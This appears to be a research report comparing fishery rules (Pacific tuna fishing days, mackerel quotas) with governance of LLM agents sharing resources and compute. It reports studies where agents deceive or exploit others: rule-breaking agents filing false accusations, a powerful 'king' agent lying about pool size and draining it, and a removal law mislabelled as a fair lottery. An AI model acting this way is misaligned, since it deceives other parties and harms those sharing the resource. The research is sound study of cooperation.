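A limit on fishing days restricts effort, while the mackerel quotas restrict the catch. Days are easier to count, because a satellite can locate a boat but can't weigh its fish. Dumping tuna also wouldn't help crews stay within a limit on days, whereas New Zealand's crews dumped fish to save quota.

The weakness is that a day isn't a fixed amount of fishing. Many boats now set out floating objects that attract tuna, with sonar that reports how many fish have gathered below. A crew can then sail straight to one with plenty of fish instead of searching. Since owners pay by the day, a higher price gives them even more reason to buy time-saving equipment.

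Suppose boats catch 30 tonnes a day at first, the stock stays constant and better equipment raises the daily catch by 2% a year.

| Year | Days allowed | Catch per day | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45,000 | 30.0 tonnes | 1.35 million tonnes |
| After 10 years | 45,000 | 36.6 tonnes | 1.65 million tonnes |
| After 10 years, with fewer days | 36,900 | 36.6 tonnes | 1.35 million tonnes |

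The members would have to cut the number of days by 18% just to keep the catch the same. The adjustment for boat length accounts for bigger boats but not for better sonar.

A limit on fishing days has the advantage that boats take fewer fish as a stock shrinks, provided the catch per day also falls. Under a fixed catch limit, they take a growing share of the stock. But catch rates off Newfoundland stayed high as the stock shrank, and tuna that gather under floating objects may also stay easy to catch. In the earlier comparison of 345 stocks, over-exploitation was much more common under limits on effort or fish size than under catch limits.

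### Why the tuna group could hold a limit

The tuna group controls access to waters that fishing companies need, including some of the best skipjack grounds in the world. A company that refuses to buy days loses that access. In early 2016, American boats went without licences for several weeks after their owners said they could not afford the days they had ordered. They returned only after a new deal. The members have also made it a condition of their licences that boats stay out of certain areas of the high seas.

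The mackerel states control their own waters just as firmly. Only 14% of the 2024 mackerel catch came from the high seas, so most of the excess came from waters where a government could have stopped it. But that government had often given the boats their quota, and other governments can't overrule it. Norway, for example, can't prevent Iceland from licensing Icelandic boats in Icelandic waters.

The tuna states also sell fishing days to the same fleets, so limiting the number of days can raise their revenue immediately. Suppose fleets will pay $7,000 a day if 50,000 days are on sale, but $8,000 if only 45,000 are. Selling fewer days raises the states' total revenue from $350 million to $360 million in the same year. Cartels make money this way too, and here it comes at the fishing companies' expense, but it also leaves fish in the water. Mackerel states mostly give quotas to their own fleets,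 which lose income at once when quotas fall and gain only later, if other countries limit their catches too.

Leaving the tuna scheme would be expensive. A country that left could sell as many fishing days as it liked, but it would have to compete on price with its former partners and could no longer trade days with them when the fish moved. A mackerel state that leaves the talks can keep fishing in its own waters and may return with a larger recent catch to support its claim. The MSC suspended its certificates for Northeast Atlantic mackerel in 2019, but the suspension applied to the whole fishery, so it gave no single country much reason to be the first to cut its quota.

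The two groups differ in other ways, including the biology of their fish and how much their budgets depend on fishing licences. Two cases can't show which difference matters most. Control of access was probably necessary to the tuna group's success, because a minimum price and a limit on days would have little effect if boats could fish there without buying days.

### A prediction about separate providers

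Several providers or governments may give agents access to the same resource, though none has overall control. Suppose a public database can safely answer 100,000 requests an hour, and three companies each let their customers' agents use it. If each company believes it deserves 40% of the capacity, the agents may send 120,000 requests an hour even though all three companies agree on the limit.

Unless some body controls access to the resource, separate providers or states will probably grant agents shares that add up to more than the safe total, even if they agree on that total and publish everyone's allowances. The excess should be largest after demand shifts or a new provider arrives, because shares based on past use will then differ from shares based on present need. In the example, the database's owner could prevent the overload by refusing extra requests, whichever company had approved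 them.

It would count against this prediction if independent providers kept their combined allowances within an accepted total for long periods, through changes in demand, even though nobody could refuse use above that total. The prediction would also fail if allowances exceeded the total just as often where one body did control access. A test should also record the unit of the limit. A cap on the number of agents, or on the hours they run, resembles a cap on fishing days and will probably allow more use each year as agents become faster, while a cap on the data or processor time they take should not.

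## Rules, votes and penalties tested on LLM agents

The agents in GovSim's newcomer test could object to a greedy fisherman but could not penalise it. Researchers have since added penalties, votes, leaders and laws. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study, one greedy outsider emptied a shared fishery within two or three rounds, and with most models the other agents' objections did not prevent this.

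The researchers then let the agents vote. When a majority voted against an agent, the program immediately put that agent's catch back into the fishery. Outcomes were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four families of models, in tests with eight runs. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 1.5% of the time.

Expelling the outsider and returning the catch later both worked less well, perhaps because too few fish were left to breed. For example, if four agents each take 10 tons from GovSim's full lake of 100 tons and the outsider takes 50, only 10 tons remain.

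| What happens after the vote | Lake at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| The outsider leaves with its catch | 20 tons |
| The catch returns a month late | 70 tons |
| The catch returns at once | 100 tons |

A real fishery can't return caught fish to the stock, because they are dead by the time anyone votes. A court can seize the catch or its value, but the stock stays smaller. Whether restitution could work for LLM agents depends on what they share. A manager can return credits to a common pool, but not processor time that an agent has already used.

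Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. Voting is still safer, since it works even if the offender ignores everyone else. But it needs a majority of honest voters, and a dishonest majority could use it to confiscate an honest agent's catch.

### False accusations

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied this kind of abuse in three games of 15 rounds each. Agents advertised products on social media in one game, competed as chatbots in another, and shared a fishery adapted from GovSim in the third. Half the agents in each group were likely to break the rules. Any agent could report another, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused for the rest of the game. The agents ran mainly on a Qwen3 model, with eight runs for each set-up.

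Some of the rule-breakers were copies of the model that the researchers had trained on harmful material unrelated to the games. In the advertising and chatbot games, these agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, however, their reports were mostly accurate.

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the agents' incentives. An advertiser gains when any competitor disappears, whereas a fisher has a particular reason to report whoever is emptying the lake. This gives limited protection against false reports, because a fisher also gains from losing an honest competitor. Other rule-breakers, who were instructed to win at all costs, filed many false reports in the fishery too.

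The researchers got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent, based on its whole record, and by penalizing repeated false reports more heavily each time. In the best case, this approach removed honest agents at half the rate of the simple version while removing the same proportion of rule-breakers. It applies Ostrom's graduated sanctions to accusers as well as offenders. Outside a simulation, agents would also need stable identities, because an operator could otherwise replace a distrusted agent with a fresh copy.

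### Paying to punish

Agents in that study gave up almost nothing by reporting, but enforcers usually have to give something up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents would do so. In its game, agents contribute to a common fund instead of harvesting from a fish stock.

Seven agents played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that power. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund. The program multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. In a group of seven, a contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's income but returns only 0.23 to the contributor. Members of the first group could then spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

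The table compares the models with people who had played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
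| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and most of them avoided the group with sanctions more often. The pattern is clearest for o1-mini, which contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. However, o3-mini at the medium setting always joined the group with sanctions. Most models played five times, but o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting played only once. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

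Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged, because it moves a token from one member to another. A punishment destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three taken away. Rewards are therefore the better choice among agents that already cooperate, but they may do little to stop an agent that profits by exploiting the others.

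In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development put costly punishment back into a shared resource with a breeding stock, letting agents pay to punish others. The agents were not told how their actions affected their income, so they had to work it out from their own results and from what more successful agents were doing. Each round, they also proposed harvest rules and voted on which to adopt.

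Before using LLMs, the researchers tried the game with ten simple programs that followed fixed formulas. Cooperation faded after they switched off punishment in round 15. Even with punishment available, the penalty had to be large enough to make up for offences that nobody noticed. If each program picks another at random every round, inspects it half the time and punishes half the offences it finds, an offender has about a 22% chance of punishment in any round, so the penalty must be at least four and a half times the value of the extra catch.

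The LLM agents decided for themselves whom to punish. Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and learning from others could produce cooperation in groups running on different models, but that some models sustained it much better than others.

### When penalties don't deter

Penalties may fail even when detection is certain. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) varied the strength of the evidence in a simulated society. At the weakest setting, offences were proved at the rate at which human police solve crimes, and at the strongest, a signed record proved every offence. Certain proof made reports effective, but the agent most inclined to offend behaved as before. This result comes from one agent in one simulation, and an earlier experiment, Law in Silico, found that agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher punishment.

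The same paper reviews tests of other arrangements. In a market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. CoopEval compared four arrangements in simpler games and found that binding contracts and mediation produced far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. Like returning the catch, these arrangements limit the damage whether or not the offender learns from it.

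*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for knowledge bases that agents edit together, gives a reason to prefer such arrangements. A warning may have no effect on an agent that keeps no memory between tasks. The proposal keeps Ostrom's graduated sanctions but adds technical limits, such as suspending an agent's privileges, and requires notifying the agent's operator.

### Laws that agents write themselves

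In the experiments so far, the researchers mostly chose the available penalties. Rehm instead let groups of five agents write their own laws as short computer programs. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove a member. The game's software tested each proposal on a copy of the lake, and the agent that wrote it could correct any errors. Voters then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically every month until the agents changed it.

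Each agent again needed 7 tons a month to survive. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 months without anyone starving. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models. A group that removed members by law could still count as a success.

| Size of the lake | Talk only | Talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

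On its own, the improvement in the first row would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons, which makes a striking result by chance more likely. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21%, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

The effect of laws also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's groups succeeded in four of five runs, up from none, while Mistral Small 4's successes fell from three to one. Four other models each gained one or two successes. On average, groups took more than the lake could replace in about a fifth of months, with or without laws, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 laws cut that share from 100% to 47%.

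The lake holds 56 tons of fish and can replace only 28 tons a month, which is enough to feed four agents but not five. Rehm tried three changes to the lake's rules.

| Change | Lasted 12 months, and no agent starved |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| One agent can pass laws without a vote | 15.0% (could be chance) |
| Agents use extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| The treasury starts with 100 tons | 27.5% |

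The last two changes, a treasury and extended reasoning, worked in different ways. Once the lake has shrunk, the group is 7 tons short each month, so a treasury of 100 tons would cover the gap for 14 months. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the fish, and many groups failed to. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members. With extended reasoning, agents passed 62% of all proposals instead of 24%, and all eleven successful groups reduced their membership.

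This complicates the finding that reasoning models free-ride. Rehm compared the same models with and without extended reasoning, which is a fairer test than comparing o1-mini with Llama, but used a different task. Extended reasoning didn't help every model. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents lasted 2.8 months with it and 10.4 months without it.

### Why agents voted against removing members

Agents often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. Across the three lakes, without the added changes, 17% of proposals would have removed a named agent immediately. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to cap catches.

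Many of the removal laws went further than they needed to. On the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 laws that named the agents to be removed would have removed at least two, and only one of the 91 passed. Agents facing removal voted for these 91 laws 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed voted for them 18% of the time. The one that passed came from a group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent that wrote it was among the four it removed, and three of those four voted for it. This group was the only one on the lake to last the year without starvation under the ordinary voting rules. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game.

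Some removal laws took effect only under a condition that had not yet arisen, so the list of immediate effects didn't mention a removal. Agents passed these more often. To test whether the ballot itself made the difference, Rehm had the eight models vote on different versions of one such law.

| What the ballot showed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| A named agent leaves now | 8.3% |
| A named agent will leave later | 32.6% |
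| No removal among the law's immediate effects | 54.7% |

In a follow-up, 15% of votes favoured the immediate removal of one agent, which the ballot didn't name. Delay therefore seems to matter more than leaving out the name. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the summary of the delayed law mentioned the removal in their reasons, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Voters who saw the full code instead of a summary were less willing to approve either version, but the gap between the two remained.

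Adding sentences to the prompt had equally large effects. In a separate test with the smallest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added text, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note about self-interest. Averaged over all lake conditions, a note requiring proof of an offence and an earlier warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling voters that the agent would die cut it by 10. The agents facing removal had done nothing wrong, so removing them would not have met the note's requirement. Voters may be less reluctant to expel a greedy outsider.

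The votes suggest that a group will agree on penalties more easily before it knows who will face them. But a law passed this way may never be applied. Of the 66 removal laws across all the games that named nobody at the time of the vote, the group later removed a member after only 24. Waiting to remove someone can also be harmful. On the smallest lake, all seven groups that first removed a member in the first three months avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh month or later. Rehm cautions that the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

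### Elected leaders

A leader can also coordinate a group without binding laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. The researchers, from the University of Toronto, Google DeepMind and other institutions, ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most groups had eight agents and played up to six rounds. In each round, candidates proposed a harvest policy and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided everyone's decisions but was not binding.

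Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups with no leader, and their resource lasted 128.6% longer. But the kind of leader mattered a great deal. The table gives the results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty, with ten runs for each type of group.

| Leadership | Lasted all six rounds | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | 118 |
| Appointed, competitive | 0% | 101 |
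| Appointed, self-interested | 40% | 165 |
| Elected, average of three types of group | 63% | 179 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 80% | 182 |
| Appointed, cares about the group and itself | 90% | 221 |

In this test, elected leaders did better on average than appointed ones, although a good appointed leader did better than an elected one. The average was lower for appointments because they included leaders whom voters would have rejected. Competitive candidates, for example, often received no votes. If nobody knows in advance which agents are selfish, avoiding the worst leaders could be worth more than occasionally getting the best one.

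The comparison with leaderless groups also exaggerates the benefit of elections. Each group that held elections had four candidates, and the losers kept fishing. Depending on the type of group, one to three of the four had instructions to give some weight to the group's interests. Part of the improvement may come from these agents' smaller catches. The groups with appointed leaders provide better evidence, since only one agent in eight had special instructions. Changing that one agent raised survival from 0% to 90%.

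In the study of 130 co-managed fisheries, leaders were hard to judge separately from results. Faulkner and colleagues avoided this problem for appointed leaders by setting their characters beforehand. When voters chose among mostly self-interested candidates, group survival fell from 50% to 10% if the prompt allowed candidates to lie.

### An agent with the power to take everything

A competitive leader did damage partly through its own catch, which averaged 35 units a round from a resource that held at most 100. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* studied this danger directly by giving one agent in four more power than the rest. Its game, SovSim, adapts an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. The agents can't talk to each other. They share a pool of $120, and whatever is left after each round doubles, up to the original $120.

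Each ordinary agent may take up to $30 per round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it.

Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all the agents leave. An agent that takes another $3 earns $1 more but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 75 cents. The incentive to take more is small in any one round, but a king can take without limit.

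Across eleven models, the proportion of runs that lasted 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The table shows six of the models, with five runs in each cell.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
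| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect of an individual limit was clearest with GPT-5. The pool always survived when its most powerful agent could take no more than $30, and never survived without that limit. The limit is loose, since $30 is twice an equal share of what a full pool can replace. If the other three agents take $15 each from a full pool and the boss takes $30, the pool recovers to $90. A king, who has no limit, could instead take the remaining $75 and end the game.

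Understanding the problem did not protect the weaker agents. o4-mini recognised every false announcement about the pool in a separate test, but its groups lasted only 1.2 rounds on average when the king could lie. The other agents could not vote, penalise the king or recover anything. GPT-4o's king usually restrained itself, but in one run that lasted to the end, it took a large share in the final round, when it no longer needed to preserve the pool.

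### No test of tradable quotas

No published experiment appears to have given LLM agents tradable quotas or secure individual shares of a total limit on a renewable resource. These are the closest counterparts to catch shares, so there is no direct evidence on whether catch shares would work for agents.

The limit on SovSim's boss and the catch caps in Rehm's game are the closest to catch shares. Rehm's agents proposed caps more often than any other law. A cap is weaker than a catch share because an agent that takes only 8 tons under a cap of 10 has no claim to the other 2 and can't sell them. A majority can also lower the agent's cap the next month.

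GovSim would need several changes before it could test catch shares. All its agents choose their catch at the same moment each month, so none can gain by fishing first, and catch shares would have no race to slow. A test would need many turns within each season and a total catch limit that ends fishing once the agents reach it. The agents would also need different fishing costs, because identical agents that fish for free have little reason to trade shares.

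Researchers could separate the effect of shares from the effect of the limit by testing groups with and without shares under monthly limits of 50 tons, which a full lake can replace, and 60 tons, which it can't. With the higher limit, five agents that each used a full share of 12 tons would empty the lake in the third month. Shares could prevent this only if the agents left part of their allowance unused or voted for a lower limit. Rehm's version already includes voting, so it would be a natural starting point.

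## Sharing compute among agents

No one has tested catch shares on LLM agents, but companies that sell computing capacity already limit how much each customer may use. Their experience shows how agents strain a shared service and how customers get around limits.

### How providers ration capacity

In the simplest arrangement, requests wait in a queue until a processor is free. A queue doesn't limit anyone's total use, so an operator that sends 1,000 requests at once makes everyone behind it wait. A rate limit prevents this by capping the requests an account may send in a minute or an hour. A usage cap covers a longer period, such as a week, and often measures processing instead of counting requests. Priority tiers let some customers use more or go first, usually because they pay more.

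Providers combine these methods. In April 2026, GitHub, a code-hosting service, had two limits on its AI coding assistant, Copilot. A session limit protected the service at busy times, and a weekly limit capped each customer's tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens counted for more on some models than on others. The Pro+ plan allowed more than five times as much use as the cheaper Pro plan.

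What counts towards a limit also matters. GitHub's *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025) announced that requests to one of the company's data services would count towards the hourly limit even if they timed out. Until then, a program could send queries too heavy to finish, keeping the servers busy without using up its allowance.

### Limits tightened in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. In a statement to VentureBeat, it cited unprecedented demand for its coding agent, Claude Code, and said account sharing and resale were slowing the service for everyone (*Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*). It also told subscribers that some customers ran Claude around the clock. The company estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers (Willison,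 2025). One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the service.

A flat fee encourages this. If another hour of an agent's work costs the provider $5 and the subscriber nothing, the subscriber will run the agent even for a result worth only 10 cents, whereas the forty-first boat in the fishery example had to cover its own costs.

GitHub had similar trouble on a larger scale. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports the company's plans for its code-hosting platform, and GitHub's own announcements cover most of the changes to Copilot.

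| Date | Service | What GitHub did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Code hosting | Began expanding capacity tenfold |
| February 2026 | Code hosting | Concluded that it had to prepare for 30 times its current scale |
| 10 April 2026 | Copilot | Announced new limits and paused new free trials |
| Later in April 2026 | Copilot | Paused new sign-ups for several plans and tightened limits again |
| 1 June 2026 | Copilot | Began charging by tokens used |
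| 17 June 2026 | Copilot | Began reopening sign-ups |

GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) blamed intense use and many simultaneous requests, but accepted that legitimate work could cause both. When GitHub paused sign-ups, it said that long-running agents, often several at once, used far more capacity than its plans allowed for. A handful of requests could cost GitHub more than the customer paid for the subscription.

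Copilot's plans used to include an allowance of "premium requests", but one request could be a short question or the start of a long job. The Pacific's fishing days had the same weakness, since a day's catch grew as boats improved. According to *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), each plan now includes monthly credits that customers use up as they use tokens, and they can buy more. GitHub also offers upgrades to customers who approach their limit (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

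Both companies save money by restricting their heaviest users, so their explanations aren't impartial. Their statements are good evidence that agents strain flat-rate services, but they don't show how much of the strain came from customers who broke the rules rather than customers using what they had paid for.

### Dividing several resources fairly

Splitting one resource equally is easy, but computing jobs need processors, memory and storage in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for dividing them. For each user, the scheduler finds the resource of which that user has the largest share, and it tries to make these largest shares equal across users. Whenever capacity is free, it runs the next task from the user whose largest share is smallest.

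In the paper's example, two users, A and B, share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, so A's largest share is of memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's largest share is of processors.

| Task started | User | A's share of memory | B's share of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | B | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | A | 44% | 33% |
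| 4 | B | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | A | 67% | 67% |

All nine processors are now busy. A runs three tasks and B runs two. If each user had received half of everything, A could have run 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, counting partial tasks.

B can't gain by exaggerating its needs. If B claims to need 4 processors per task, the rule gives it 6 processors but only 1.5 GB of memory, enough for 1.5 real tasks instead of two.

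When users trade resources, one can gain by lying about what it needs. Suppose each user starts with half of everything and trades at market prices. If both are honest, A gets enough for 4.09 tasks and B enough for 1.64, and together they use all the memory. If B pretends to need 2 GB per task, B gets enough for 1.80 tasks and A only enough for 3.60. The same lie gains B nothing under dominant resource fairness.

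Users sometimes game schedulers. Ghodsi and colleagues' slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, describe a search company that gave users their own machines if they kept the machines busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing but occupy the processor.

Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, point out that the rule treats all the machines as one large computer. If one server has 1 processor and 14 GB while another has 8 processors and 4 GB, only two of A's three tasks will fit. They propose a version for unequal servers. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, prefer a different rule when jobs arrive and finish at random, and argue that protection against false claims then matters little. Such protection may matter more if operators set agents to search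 for ways around a scheduler.

### Google's internal market

A market can use information that a central scheduler lacks, such as how hard it would be for a team to move its software. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment inside Google in which engineering teams received budgets of internal money and traded long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters (groups of machines). Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters, then raised the price of anything for which demand exceeded supply.

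Suppose a busy cluster and a quiet one each have 100 processors. Three teams want 50 processors each, and all of them already use the busy cluster. Moving to the quiet one would cost the first team $3 per processor, the second $2 and the third $0.80.

| Round | Price in busy cluster | Price in quiet cluster | Processors wanted in busy cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.20 | $1.00 | 150 |
| 2 | $1.60 | $1.00 | 150 |
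| 3 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 100 |

In the third round, the third team saves $1 per processor by moving, which is more than the move costs. It leaves, so demand matches supply and the auction ends. The team that can move most cheaply is the one that moves, without anyone at Google needing to know what moving would cost.

Google had run six auctions when Stokely and colleagues wrote their paper. Several large teams sold capacity in crowded clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. The paper doesn't compare these teams with a similar group outside the market, so we can't tell how much of the movement the auctions caused. Some teams learned to profit from price changes between auctions. Google redesigned its budgeting partly to discourage hoarding and exaggerated requests.

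Such markets had a poor record elsewhere. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues note that researchers kept proposing markets that did not catch on. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions for research computing in which some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of bidding. Its remedies were a fixed price, at a premium, for anyone who wanted capacity at once, and a tax on saved credits.

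Software agents could take over the chore of bidding. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could spend on processing power, data or priority. The aim is that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and one pays 60 for a priority slot. This meets the aim if the buyer prefers the slot plus 40 credits and the other user prefers to keep all 100.

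This is a proposal rather than an experiment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets may not produce equal bargaining power. A more capable agent may bid better or do more with what it buys. People without agents would need some other way to have their interests counted.

### Agents sharing an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* tested what LLM agents do when use today reduces supply tomorrow. Four copies of one model each needed 10 kWh of electricity a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh to store. Together they were 11 kWh short each night and could take that from a shared reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled according to the same growth equation as the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, so it refilled fastest when half full.

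Agents could also reduce their flexible demand or contribute their surplus to the reserve. The electricity grid covered any remaining shortage, but the agents were instructed to limit their use of it and to each maintain their own supply. They were also warned that heavy use could reduce what the group had later. The agents could not communicate and did not know the game would last 24 rounds.

The researchers varied the speed of renewal and ran each setup ten times. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its most productive level, averaged over the whole game.

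| Fastest possible renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents kept the reserve healthy when it could meet their needs and overused it when it could not. When the reserve renewed most slowly, requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times its maximum renewal rate, depending on the model. The reserve effectively ran out in 29 of 30 runs. Almost all the resulting grid use came in the second half of the game. Yet the group initially needed to save only about 1.8 kWh a round, less than 5% of its nightly demand.

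The researchers checked whether depletion was avoidable by calculating what two kinds of ideal user would do. A planner chose one policy to give the whole group the best service, while each user under open access looked after only itself. Both preserved the reserve when they valued service 5% less for each round of delay. At 10%, the self-interested users ran it down by 35.6% and 58.2% in the two scarce conditions, much as the LLM agents did.

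Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the outcome, at least within the simple policies the researchers considered. The agents behaved as if they cared too little about later rounds, but they may instead have failed to coordinate or misunderstood how the reserve renewed. Having the models reason longer cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but did not clearly help the other two models.

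In this game, a reserve stopped renewing itself once it was empty, but a monthly pool of credits refills no matter how little is left. The experiment is therefore better evidence about short-sighted agents than about what will happen to a computing service.

### Where compute differs from fish

A service's owner can count every request and refuse the next one. The owner doesn't have to trust users' reports, as New Zealand did, or estimate a hidden stock, as Canada did with cod. But the owner has this control only within its own system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share and none can control alone.

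Overusing compute also causes delay, whereas overfishing can wipe out a stock. If a service that can handle 100 requests a minute receives 120 a minute for ten minutes, a queue of 200 builds up. If demand then falls to 80 a minute, the queue clears in another ten minutes. Agents that keep resending delayed requests could prolong the congestion, but the owner can limit retries too. The owner can also buy more machines, an option that fishery managers don't have for fish stocks.

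Idle processor time can't be saved, so a fixed cap set for peak demand can waste capacity when demand is low. Dominant resource fairness avoids this by lending out whatever is free. If A has no work, B can run three tasks instead of two. Copilot's weekly limit was also partly flexible in April 2026. Customers who reached it could continue if they had premium requests left and let the service choose the model.

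### Split accounts, resale and hoarding

Metering counts what each account uses, but it doesn't reveal who controls the account. Suppose B opens a second account in the earlier example. The scheduler now sees three users and sets each one's largest share at 40%. B's two accounts together run 2.4 tasks instead of two, while A's total falls from three to 1.8. The rule protects A if B lies about what its tasks need, but not if B poses as two users. Equal budgets of credits have the same weakness, because a second account brings a second budget.

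Free allowances encourage this kind of evasion. When GitHub (2026) paused new trials of Copilot Pro, it cited a significant rise in abuse of the trial system. Three days later it suspended existing trials as well. It did not say how people had abused the trials, but opening new accounts to get more free use is an obvious possibility. Charging by use removes much of the incentive, since splitting work between two accounts costs the same as doing it all in one, but it doesn't help where each new account comes with something free.

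Account sharing works the other way round, with several people using one customer's allowance. Providers forbid resale, whereas fisheries economists recommend tradable quotas. The difference is that fishing quotas add up to the total catch limit, while GitHub sets its caps so that most customers never reach them. Suppose ten subscribers may each use 100 units but use only 20 on average. The provider needs capacity for about 200 units. If the subscribers sell what they don't need, total use could rise to 1,000 units without anyone exceeding a cap. To allow trade safely, the provider would have to set caps that it could honour even if every customer used their full allowance at once.

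Hoarding is more wasteful with compute than with fish. Fish that a quota owner doesn't catch stay in the sea, but when a team reserves 100 processors and uses 60, the other 40 sit idle while others wait. Taking back unused processors gives the team a reason to keep them busy with pointless work, as users of the search company's machines did. Charging for the reservation works better, because the team can reduce its bill by giving up the 40 spare processors but not by keeping them busy.

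## Web data and AI crawlers

A company that sells computing capacity can limit or close a customer's account. Most websites let anyone read their pages without an account, so their owners must work out who is visiting before they can limit anyone. AI systems now fetch so many pages that many owners have tried to limit them, and these restrictions have also hurt harmless visitors.

### Crawlers for training, search and single users

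AI companies fetch web pages for three purposes, and the largest companies use a separate crawler name for each (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*). The table lists OpenAI's crawler names.

| Purpose | Crawler | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | Collects pages in bulk to train models |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Indexes pages so that a chatbot can find and cite them |
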